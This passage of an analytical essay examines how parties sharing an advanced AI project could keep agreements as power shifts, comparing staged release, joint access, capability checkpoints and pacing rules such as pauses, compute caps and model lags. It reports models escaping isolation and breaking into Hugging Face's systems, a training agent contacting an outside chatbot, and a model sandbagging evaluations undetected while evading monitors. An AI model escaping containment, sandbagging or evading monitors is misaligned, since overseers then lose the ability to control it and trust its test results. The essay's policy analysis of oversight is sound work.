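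The players were also individuals deciding alone, whereas a government or a company's board has factions, advisers and time to calculate. But experience seems to bring people's behaviour closer to what the theory predicts. In the last three rounds of Quek's main game, the rate of war fell to 6 percent with enforcement and averaged 65 percent without it. If professional negotiators are more like practised players than new ones, they may be better at keeping a sound bargain and quicker to leave an unsound one.

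These experiments differ most from the case of a shared AI in that the researchers announced each shift in advance and then imposed it. No player could speed it up, slow it down or hide it. With a shared AI, A and B would have to agree on the pace themselves, and B might then secretly break the agreement. Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only how A responds to a pace that B is certain to keep. Quek did hide the other side's cost of war from some players, and war was about as common when the cost was hidden (39 percent) as when it was known (40 percent). But hiding a cost is quite different from hiding an advance, because an advance changes what the other side can do.

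### Raising the stakes slowly

Experiments on gradually rising stakes address a different problem, in which people would gain by cooperating but doubt that others will do their part. In *One Step at a Time* (2020), Ye, Zheng, Nikolov and Asher had groups work on a joint task that succeeded only if every member contributed. Some groups faced a high required contribution from the start, others began with a low one and jumped to the high level after a few periods, and a third set climbed to it in steps. All the groups ended at the same high level, so their cooperation there could be compared directly, and the groups that climbed in steps cooperated most successfully.

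In *Building Rational Cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma twice. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers kept the total stakes constant and varied how much was at risk in each game. The pairs did best when most of the stakes, though not all, came in the second game. A small first game lets cooperative players recognise each other at little risk and gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate until the larger game.

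Neither experiment changes anyone's relative power. A partner who contributes at low stakes has the same strength when the stakes are high, so past conduct is useful evidence about later conduct. A learns much less from B's conduct while B is weak, because a weak B would keep to the terms whether or not it meant to honour them later. The commitment problem also doesn't stem from doubt about B's character. A successful trial period might convince both sides that their joint procedures work and still leave A with the same reason to break the bargain before its position worsens.

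In both sets of experiments, cooperation was more common when an early breach gained little compared with carrying on. The first game in Andreoni and Samuelson's design put little at risk, and declining players in Nanjing fought less when an immediate fight was worth less. A and B could apply this by ensuring that a party that leaves in the first years can take little of value with it. But holding back the benefits until B is the stronger party would have the same effect as growing stakes and give A more reason to leave early.

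## Releasing capabilities in stages

In a staged release, a finished AI model goes from its developer's researchers to the rest of the staff, then to selected partners and finally to the public, with a test and a decision before each move. This controls who can use a capability and when, but it does not delay the capability's development. AI companies adopted the practice to prevent accidents and misuse, not to protect bargains between principals. It has been used in AI for longer than the other three remedies.

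The best-known early case is OpenAI's text-generating model GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the model in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released a version less than a tenth of the size immediately and larger ones in May and August, while outside researchers studied the full model. It released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two outsiders, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own reproduction. Each public release was a stronger model, so the public got the capability in steps, whereas companies today mostly stage access to a single model.

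### The gates inside one company

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages. A Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move between stages.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
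| Research | Researchers, in training and tests | A sealed environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their daily work | The internet, staff messages, OpenAI's source code and infrastructure | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside | A much wider range of tasks and settings | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

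Before staff can use a model in their daily work, OpenAI tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. Some tests check for one failure, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of past coding tasks to see how the new model would have handled them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes such a replay for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. Over more than 54,000 tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

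The gate before public release adds automated attacks on the safeguards and, for the most capable models, outside testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an evaluation group. OpenAI also reviews the warnings from its monitors during internal use.

The company makes these decisions itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level needs them during development too. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first Critical model, able to find unknown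 security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The Critical rating raised the standard for safeguards but did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra to the public two days later.

If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release. In August 2026 it paused some training of its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early signs that Astra might be Critical and a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking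 three minutes later, but the work ran for about two and a half more hours before OpenAI stopped it.

The model mainly responsible for the July break-in was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a check just before release would never have applied to it. Developers have only partly moved their checks to earlier stages. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models in internal use only in some cases. By September, OpenAI was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company said it was still working towards a full safety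 case, meaning a comprehensive argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the partner stage

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a separate stage for partners. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) dates the restricted release to 7 April. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered it to organisations that could repair them. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to 100 million dollars in usage credits to the project. It also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security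 Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published such an account without putting the model on sale.

Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5, for everyone, and Mythos 5, for vetted users, are the same underlying model. Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 runs without some of these safeguards. Anthropic thus made most uses of the capability available to everyone and restricted the most dangerous ones, with no clear date for wider access to Mythos 5. OpenAI runs comparable programmes for vetted users in cyber defence and the life sciences.

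### How large the steps are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Claude Fable 5.2 then raised the record from 169 to 174. GPT-6 Astra, which held the previous record, had come out less than ten weeks before. At the earlier rate, the record would have risen only 2.6 points in that time. One pair of releases is weak evidence of a faster trend, because records fall at irregular intervals, but it does show that a model can pass every gate and still be a large step up for outsiders.

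The size of a step also depends on the test used to measure it. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*, a vendor's post that quotes Anthropic's figures, compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. The score rose from 80.8 to 93.9 percent on a test of repairing real software, and from 42.3 to 97.6 percent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

A and B have no way to convert such figures into the share each could lock in by leaving, which is the quantity their bargain depends on. The size of an index point is a convention, so five points near 170 may not bring the same practical gain as five points near 120. Models with equal scores can also differ a good deal in use. Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that the two models roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points less on tasks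 taken from Epoch's own work.

Power also depends on the resources a party has for using the model. OpenAI ran 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, and a party with a tenth of the chips could not do the same with the same model. Some abilities matter only past a threshold, so a small rise in the index could allow a model to break into well-defended systems unaided, while a large rise in mathematical ability left the balance between A and B unchanged. If both principals receive the model at the same time, the index can jump without much change in their relative power.

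The index is more useful for estimating roughly how many months one party's best model is behind another's, provided both parties disclose what they have.

### Why staging can widen the gap between principals

Staged release smooths the change for outsiders, but the party that hosts the model can use all of its capabilities from the first day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a rare estimate of how much this early access helps. In March 2026, before any partner had Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that the model let them produce about four times as much as they could without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. The staff's advantage over outsiders was smaller still, because outsiders already had Claude Opus 4.6. But the public had no comparable model for at least ten weeks, and during that time the staff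 were using Mythos Preview to build better AI.

An early lead of this kind may compound. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first externally released model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's staff had access to it before the public did. Research use can also be on a larger scale than anything offered to customers, as with the 10,000 agents, and this scale is one of OpenAI's reasons for controlling the research stage so tightly.

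Suppose B hosts the shared AI and A could now lock in a share of 0.8 by breaking the bargain. A new model would cut that share to 0.68 while only B has it. If the discount factor is 0.95 and each side loses 0.05 in a break, then under the bargaining model's test A gets 0.75 by breaking now and at most 0.74 by staying, so the bargain fails. A promise by B to restore A's position a year later by widening access would not help, because B could break the bargain while it is ahead, and until it gives up that lead it will accept nothing less than a break would bring. Dividing A's later access into finer stages would not help either, since B's advantage is greatest before the first stage.

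If A is the host, the danger comes at the end of the process. A could lock in 0.92 while it alone has the model, but only 0.8 once B has full access. It gets 0.87 by leaving first and at most 0.86 by giving B full access at once. Four quarterly stages would leave that maximum at 0.86. Four annual stages would raise it to 0.88, just above what A gets by leaving, but B would spend years with an inferior version. A might not need to break the bargain openly, because it could keep finding reasons to delay the next stage.

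These figures assume that one model is worth 0.12 of everything at stake. If it were worth half as much, A could get up to 0.80 by staying, despite B's head start, and the bargain would pass comfortably. Nobody has measured the value of a ten-week lead, and that value probably changes as models become better at improving their successors.

### Access for every principal at the same time

The most direct correction is to let all principals enter each stage at the same time. A and B would each send staff to the research stage and start internal use on the same day. They would also need equal terms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how much two parties' use of the same underlying model can differ. A principal with the filtered version and few chips would not really have equal access, even if it started on the same day.

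Simultaneous access adds risk because more people handle a model that has not yet passed its tests. OpenAI relies on isolation at the research stage because it cannot yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Sending small teams from A and B to one sealed site would therefore be safer than giving each side a copy. Forethought's scheme of dividing the encrypted model among the founding members could enforce this if they agreed to decrypt it only for joint use.

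The principals would also have to limit what the host does with the model between gates. Some of the technical means already exist. OpenAI monitors all use of its frontier models inside the company, and a central system can stop the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order. At present only OpenAI can give that order. In a shared project, a joint body would need the same power, and records of how much each principal had used the model and for what. The agreement could also bar the host from using the model in its own separate programme until the other principals had it.

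Outside inspectors have begun to work within companies. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside. OpenAI chose these inspectors and agreed on the protocols, but a principal would want the right to send its own inspectors.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a stronger gate. Qualified third parties would have to test the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, and the government could block the release of a model that presented unacceptable ones. The developer would no longer have the final say on release. But blocking release alone would not stop the developer from continuing to use the model, and one government's veto would do little to reassure a principal in another country.

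### Agreed capability checkpoints

A checkpoint is a level of capability at which development stops until the parties agree to continue. Unlike a gate on access, it holds back the host as well as everyone else. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes formal checkpoints at which a project must make a positive case for safety before continuing, overseen by a board whose decisions are binding. The project would also have to report at regular intervals, whenever it passed set amounts of computing power, and whenever worrying capabilities appeared. For A and B, the case would also have to cover what each of them could do alone with the next model.

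AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, includes a policy supplement called *Capability Scaling Strategy*. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with one of the scenario's authors, describe a pause in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI". They compare such systems to people who work faster and for less money, and whose numbers double once or twice a year.

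A single late checkpoint cannot keep the steps before it small. The scenario also has economic growth of about 85 percent by 2032–33, well before the pause. If the benefits of a shared AI grew at close to that rate, slowing the power shift would not be enough to hold the bargain together, as the earlier calculation for growing benefits showed. The plan would have to keep the parties level, which it does aim to do. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists comparable capability for companies in several countries among the plan's principles.

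A bargain that can survive only small steps needs checkpoints closer together. Suppose A and B placed one at every third point on the Epoch index, starting from 169. At 14 points a year, they would reach one about every eleven weeks. They would still have passed the checkpoint at 172 when they moved from 169 to 174, because a developer usually scores a model after training it. To avoid this, they would have to test unfinished versions during training or set the checkpoints by computing power, which they can calculate before training.

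The principals would also need to trust the score. In tests where OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. A host that wanted to pass a checkpoint unnoticed could tell the model to score low. Testers from every principal should therefore have direct access to the model, and at least one trigger should not depend on the model's answers.

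### A head start for defenders

The main argument for keeping early access private is that it gives defenders time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", when advances in AI can briefly favour defenders. Glasswing offers some support for this argument. In its first weeks, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Anthropic also found that the model needed only 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly known Windows flaw. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have exploited flaws before defenders fixed them.

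Repairs have been slow in any case. Anthropic says the difficulty has moved from finding flaws to fixing them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that had been sent to the software's maintainers. The nine weeks between the partners' access and the public release of Fable 5 were too short for most of this work, so the filters on Fable 5 have had to provide much of the protection.

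This is a good reason to delay public release but a poor one to delay another principal's access. All of Glasswing's launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. A principal elsewhere would benefit from many of the repairs because it uses much of the same software. Until the flaws are fixed, however, anyone who knows about them could use them to attack, and a principal without the model cannot tell how the host is using it. Giving both sides the unrestricted model would let each search the other's systems for flaws. A joint team at the sealed site could run the searches instead, reporting flaws in shared software to its maintainers and flaws in a principal's own systems only to that principal.

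## Shared rules that limit the pace of development

Staged release controls who can use a new model, but the developer still decides when to develop it. A rule on pace delays development for every company or country it covers. No industry or group of states has yet adopted such a rule, so the evidence comes from theoretical models and a few short pauses by single companies.

The fullest set of options comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2040* scenario. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose four kinds of rule for American companies, which they think could also work between countries with some changes. They call the proposals tentative, having spent less than a week on them.

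A rule could help A and B by slowing the development of the AI they share, and with it the growth of the benefits at stake, or by slowing the shift in power between them. Most of the rules are much better at slowing development than at slowing the shift in power.

### A temporary pause

The simplest rule bans any improvement in frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Lifland and colleagues suggest enforcing it by, for example, making companies spend all their computing power (compute) on serving customers. They see such a pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule that lets training resume.

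Chip deliveries continue while research is paused, so progress is faster once research resumes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months at full speed, and compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone pauses. After a 36-month pause at the start, the leading country would make the same progress in 3.6 months. After a 12-month pause, the same equations give about 11 months, so pausing for a year delays AI that surpasses human scientists by only about five months.

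Companies that expected a long pause would probably buy fewer chips, which Gan's model leaves out. But unless the rule also limits new data centres, a pause makes capability gains less smooth, because a steady rise becomes a period of no growth followed by a steeper rise.

A pause could even make the bargain harder to keep. When A's share fell from 0.8 to 0.2 in 24 equal annual steps, the bargain narrowly passed every test, provided the AI's yearly benefit stayed constant. Suppose instead that the benefit would double immediately without a pause, and a pause delays the doubling by ten years. More of the total value then arrives after A has weakened. A could get at most about 0.70 of that value by staying in the bargain, but could still get 0.75 by breaking it. Pausing only the shared AI therefore works against A if B's strength keeps growing during the pause.

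The pauses so far have been unilateral and short. OpenAI's two pauses in August and September 2026 lasted less than four weeks in total. Both followed failures to contain its models, and OpenAI alone decided when to resume.

Without such an incident, Anthropic chose to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the delay very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days,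 though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Principals need the same thing, because if A can end a pause whenever it likes, B learns little from the pause about what A will do next year.

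### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

A government could also limit the compute available for research without banning the research. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

Companies would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with few exceptions, so auditors would not need to judge whether each experiment was really about safety. A company could still label capability research as safety work, but its rivals could read the results.

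In Gan's model, cutting the research share from 50 to 5 percent lengthens the 18-month climb to about 33 months. The time less than doubles partly because extra research compute has diminishing returns and partly because the stock of chips keeps growing. After about 20 months, 5 percent of the stock is as much compute as 50 percent was at the start. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities regularly and adjust the minimum shares, which could offset this growth if the government acted quickly enough.

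Nearly all of the delay comes early. By the same equations, the first half of Gan's capability scale takes about 29 months instead of 15, and the second half takes about four instead of three. By the second half, the companies have many more chips, and their models are good enough to speed up research. The scale does not measure power, so equal distances on it need not matter equally to A and B. Still, a fixed share does little to slow the rapid gains at the end, which A has most reason to fear.

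The rule also limits each principal's research compute in proportion to its total compute. If A has five times as much compute as B, it keeps five times the research compute as long as both stocks grow at the same rate. But if B doubles its stock each year while A's grows by 50%, A's advantage falls below two to one within four years, with or without the rule.

Even the compute set aside for customers can strengthen a principal, since B's customers could include its own ministries and armed forces. Minimum shares therefore slow the shared AI's development but leave most of the shift in power in place, unless the parties also limit how many chips each may acquire.

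### A cap on research compute

A cap limits capability research directly and lets companies divide the rest of their compute as they like. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute. The share for customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the shares for other research and for misuse monitors each rise from 4 to 11 percent.

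Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Gan's equations imply a similar delay, about nine months, if a company cuts its research share from 64 to 15 percent at the start of an 18-month climb. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use that time to put a more durable policy in place.

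The cap depends on what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and admit they have no precise definition. A broad definition closes a loophole, but it also puts some useful safety work under the 15 percent cap. Auditors would have to check companies' records of their chip use, and a company might hide or misreport some of that use.

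The base matters a good deal for B, because an allowance of 15 percent of its current stock grows with every data centre it builds. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests limiting AI research to 10 percent of the compute spending at the end of 2026, or to none. If each principal's allowance stayed at a tenth of its own 2026 compute spending, B could keep building data centres without gaining on A in research compute.

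A fixed allowance would therefore slow both the shift and the shared AI's development, provided both sides obeyed it. But B could still cheat and use its extra chips to advance faster. This is one reason Gan finds that a pause agreement becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts.

### A lag on the models that do research

AI research itself uses AI models, so each better model can speed up work on the next one, a process called recursive self-improvement. A lag slows this process by keeping the newest models out of AI research for a time. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own aims on to its successor.

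Amodei proposes a shorter waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic is starting with 14 days as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. He compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where only stopping the car is safe.

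Lifland is less dismissive. In his model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. All of these figures are medians of wide ranges.

The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small updates, none significant enough to start a new waiting period.

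A lag appeals to A and B because it targets the process by which a small lead could become a large one. A lag of 60 to 90 days would have covered most or all of the ten-week head start that Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview. In a shared project, the lag should last at least until every principal has the model, so that the host cannot turn early access into a further lead.

But the lag has to bind both sides. Suppose A is six months ahead and only A observes a nine-month lag. A's researchers would work with a model from nine months ago, while B's could use one as good as A's from six months ago, so A would do its research with a worse model than B despite being ahead. Even if both sides observe the lag, B could still close the gap by building more data centres.

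### A ceiling on assessed risk

A risk ceiling is meant to limit danger directly, rather than through rough proxies such as compute and waiting times. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed exactly at this ceiling would accumulate a risk of about 11 percent over one year and 45 percent over five.

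In August they called this rule their best guess at the ideal regime. It would reward a company for using safer but less efficient methods, and let the company advance faster when it had strong evidence of safety. They also warned that the rule needs more preparation than the others, and that it is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government because it relies on subjective judgement.

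By November, Westover was arguing on the same group's blog against relying on such assessments yet. Westover objects to a rule that would make a company halt development unless it can convince auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape control. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would therefore have to use loose judgement under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and Westover expects them to approve dangerous models.

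A check on deployment could also come too late. Spies could steal the methods behind a dangerous model before its developer deployed or even finished building it. Westover compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Assessors might also make the opposite error and hold a company back long enough for an adversary to overtake it.

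Westover adds that a company's promise to stop once the situation becomes dangerous is hard for other parties to believe, whereas slowing down now is a visible sacrifice. The same is true of B. Slowing now would signal B's good intentions and also limit what B could do if it later changed its mind.

Amodei still wants governments to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's interest against their own. But he would prefer to set the pace mainly by capping research compute.

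A risk ceiling could itself shift power between principals, because it lets the party with the better safety case go faster. A breakthrough in B's safety research might allow B to overtake A with the assessors' approval. A and B could avoid this by sharing their safety research, which would also give the assessors one body of evidence to judge.

### When a rival ignores the rules

Gan tests versions of these rules in a scenario where only the leading country adopts them. At full speed, the leader has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophic failure or losing control of AI before it completes the climb. With the rival left out of the calculation, a risk ceiling lowers this chance to 65 percent and a model lag to 68 percent.

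Gan then adds a rival that starts six months behind and races at full speed. The rival advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. The global risk is 80 percent if neither country slows down. It rises to 97 percent if the leader adopts the risk ceiling and to 87 percent if the leader adopts the lag.

| Rule the leader adopts alone | Global risk | Part caused by the rival | Shortest catch-up time (months) | Global risk if the rival continues after the leader finishes |
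|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13% | 9.9 | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with more safety research | 29% | 10% | 0.0 | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 71% | 18% | 0.0 | 96% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 4.5 | 86% |
| 25% for safety, research not cut | 57% | 16% | 9.9 | 99% |
| Model lag | 87% | 36% | 3.9 | 97% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 1.5 | 99% |

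The reversal happens because the ceiling and the lag slow the leader mainly in the second half of the capability scale. Gan assumes that a full-speed leader spends only the last three months in this half but incurs three quarters of its risk there. While the slowed leader is still in this half, the rival catches up and has highly capable AI too, but it has accumulated safety knowledge only half as fast as a full-speed leader would. The world then has two very dangerous programmes at the same time, and for longer.

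The compute floor, which leaves 5 percent for capability research, causes most of its delay early, when models are weaker. It also gives the leader more safety research. Either slower research or extra safety work alone can bring the global risk down to 57 percent, and the two together bring it down to 41 percent.

A stricter floor can do worse. With a research share of 0.85 percent, about the smallest that keeps the leader ahead, the global risk is 67 percent because the rival has much more time to cause a catastrophe itself.

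Gan describes the inputs as an illustrative scenario. The 75 percent risk, the 18-month climb and the rival's six-month lag come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, whose members also proposed most of the rules. Gan had to assume other inputs, such as how quickly each side learns to make AI safe.

The main results depend most on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either completes the climb, for example because the winner intervenes against the other's programme. If the rival's programme carries on, the reversal disappears. The ceiling then leaves the global risk at 99 percent, and the lag lowers it slightly, to 97. The floor gives the lowest risk in the table, 86 percent. The 12-month pause with more safety research, which did best in the main results, leaves the risk at 94.

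The assumption that whoever finishes first can end the other side's programme also makes a bargain harder to keep. It implies that the last step is a decisive jump in power, so A and B would probably break their agreement before reaching it.

The catch-up time measures the balance between principals. It is how long the rival would need to draw level if the leader stopped, and it starts at 12 months. In an open race, it never falls below 9.9 months. If the leader slows down alone, it falls to 4.5 months under the floor, 1.5 under the ceiling, and zero under the 12-month pause. A party that slows down alone therefore makes the balance shift against it faster. The exception is the safety minimum that takes compute from customers, which lowers the global risk without shortening the catch-up time, but doesn't delay capability.

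If both countries pause for 12 months, the global risk is 27 percent, only slightly below the 29 percent if the leader pauses alone. At this length, the main benefit of a mutual pause is that the capability gap between the countries stays the same.

### Who wants to slow down, and on what terms

Much of this debate started with *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. In it, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and they stressed that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

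In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress has sped up drastically since the summer because AI is doing more of the work of building its successors. He also fears that a more capable version of the swarm that broke into Hugging Face could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two would help because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal about alignment from them, which was not true in 2023.

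Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators inside every company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours.

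David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, was among those who replied that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he said, their proposal was just an election-season trick or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Amodei accepts part of the argument about adversaries. He writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Lifland and colleagues answer that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

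In Gan's scenario, diffusion from the leader accounts for 81 percent of the rival's initial progress, a figure Gan derives from assumed lags rather than measurements. If the figure is accurate, this reply would be strong. But the rival's own research would also continue, and would eventually allow it to overtake a leader that slows too much.

The US government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

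*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. None of these commitments limits how fast a company may improve its models, and the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. The auditors might later help enforce a rule on pace, but for now the accord slows neither the AI's development nor a shift in power.

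*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including the waiting period. Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that Anthropic can both race to build superintelligence and set an example of caution. Its example may raise other companies' safety standards, but its speed pushes them to go faster, and Mowshowitz thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

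Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. He then wants it to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects that making the risk very small will take many years, much longer than the American lead would allow. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

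Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. The controls limit the rising party's growth outside any agreement, which most pacing rules fail to do. But the stronger side imposes them without the weaker side's consent. China would have to accept limits on its research as well as its chips, and would probably want something in return. In a bargain over a shared AI, the stronger side could offer the weaker side a larger guaranteed share, or an agreed end date for the limits on its chips.

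## Checking a pacing agreement, and how long it can last

If China accepted limits on its chips and research in return for a larger guaranteed share of a shared AI, the two sides would be bargaining over power as well as what the AI produces. The calculations for A and B have mostly taken the shift in power as given. Negotiating over that shift makes a bargain much easier to keep, but only if each side can check what the other is doing.

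### Bargaining over the sources of power

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) builds a two-period model of Fearon's suggestion that a rising state could limit its own strength. In the standard version, two states divide a territory in each period, and their chances of winning a war change on their own. Chadefaux adds a stock of resources, such as weapons, which the states also divide. A state's share of the resources in one period determines its chance of winning in the next.

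In this model, the rising state can give up enough resources today that it will be too weak to demand much more tomorrow, which makes its promise not to do so credible. War never happens in the model, however large or sudden the shift in power would otherwise have been.

In the earlier example of a single jump from 0.8 to 0.2, suppose B limits its growth so that A could still lock in about 0.69 next year, and also gives A the whole benefit this year. A then does as well by keeping the bargain as by breaking it. B has to give up most of its growth, but it is still better off, because it averages 0.25 of the yearly benefit, compared with 0.15 if A breaks the bargain at once.

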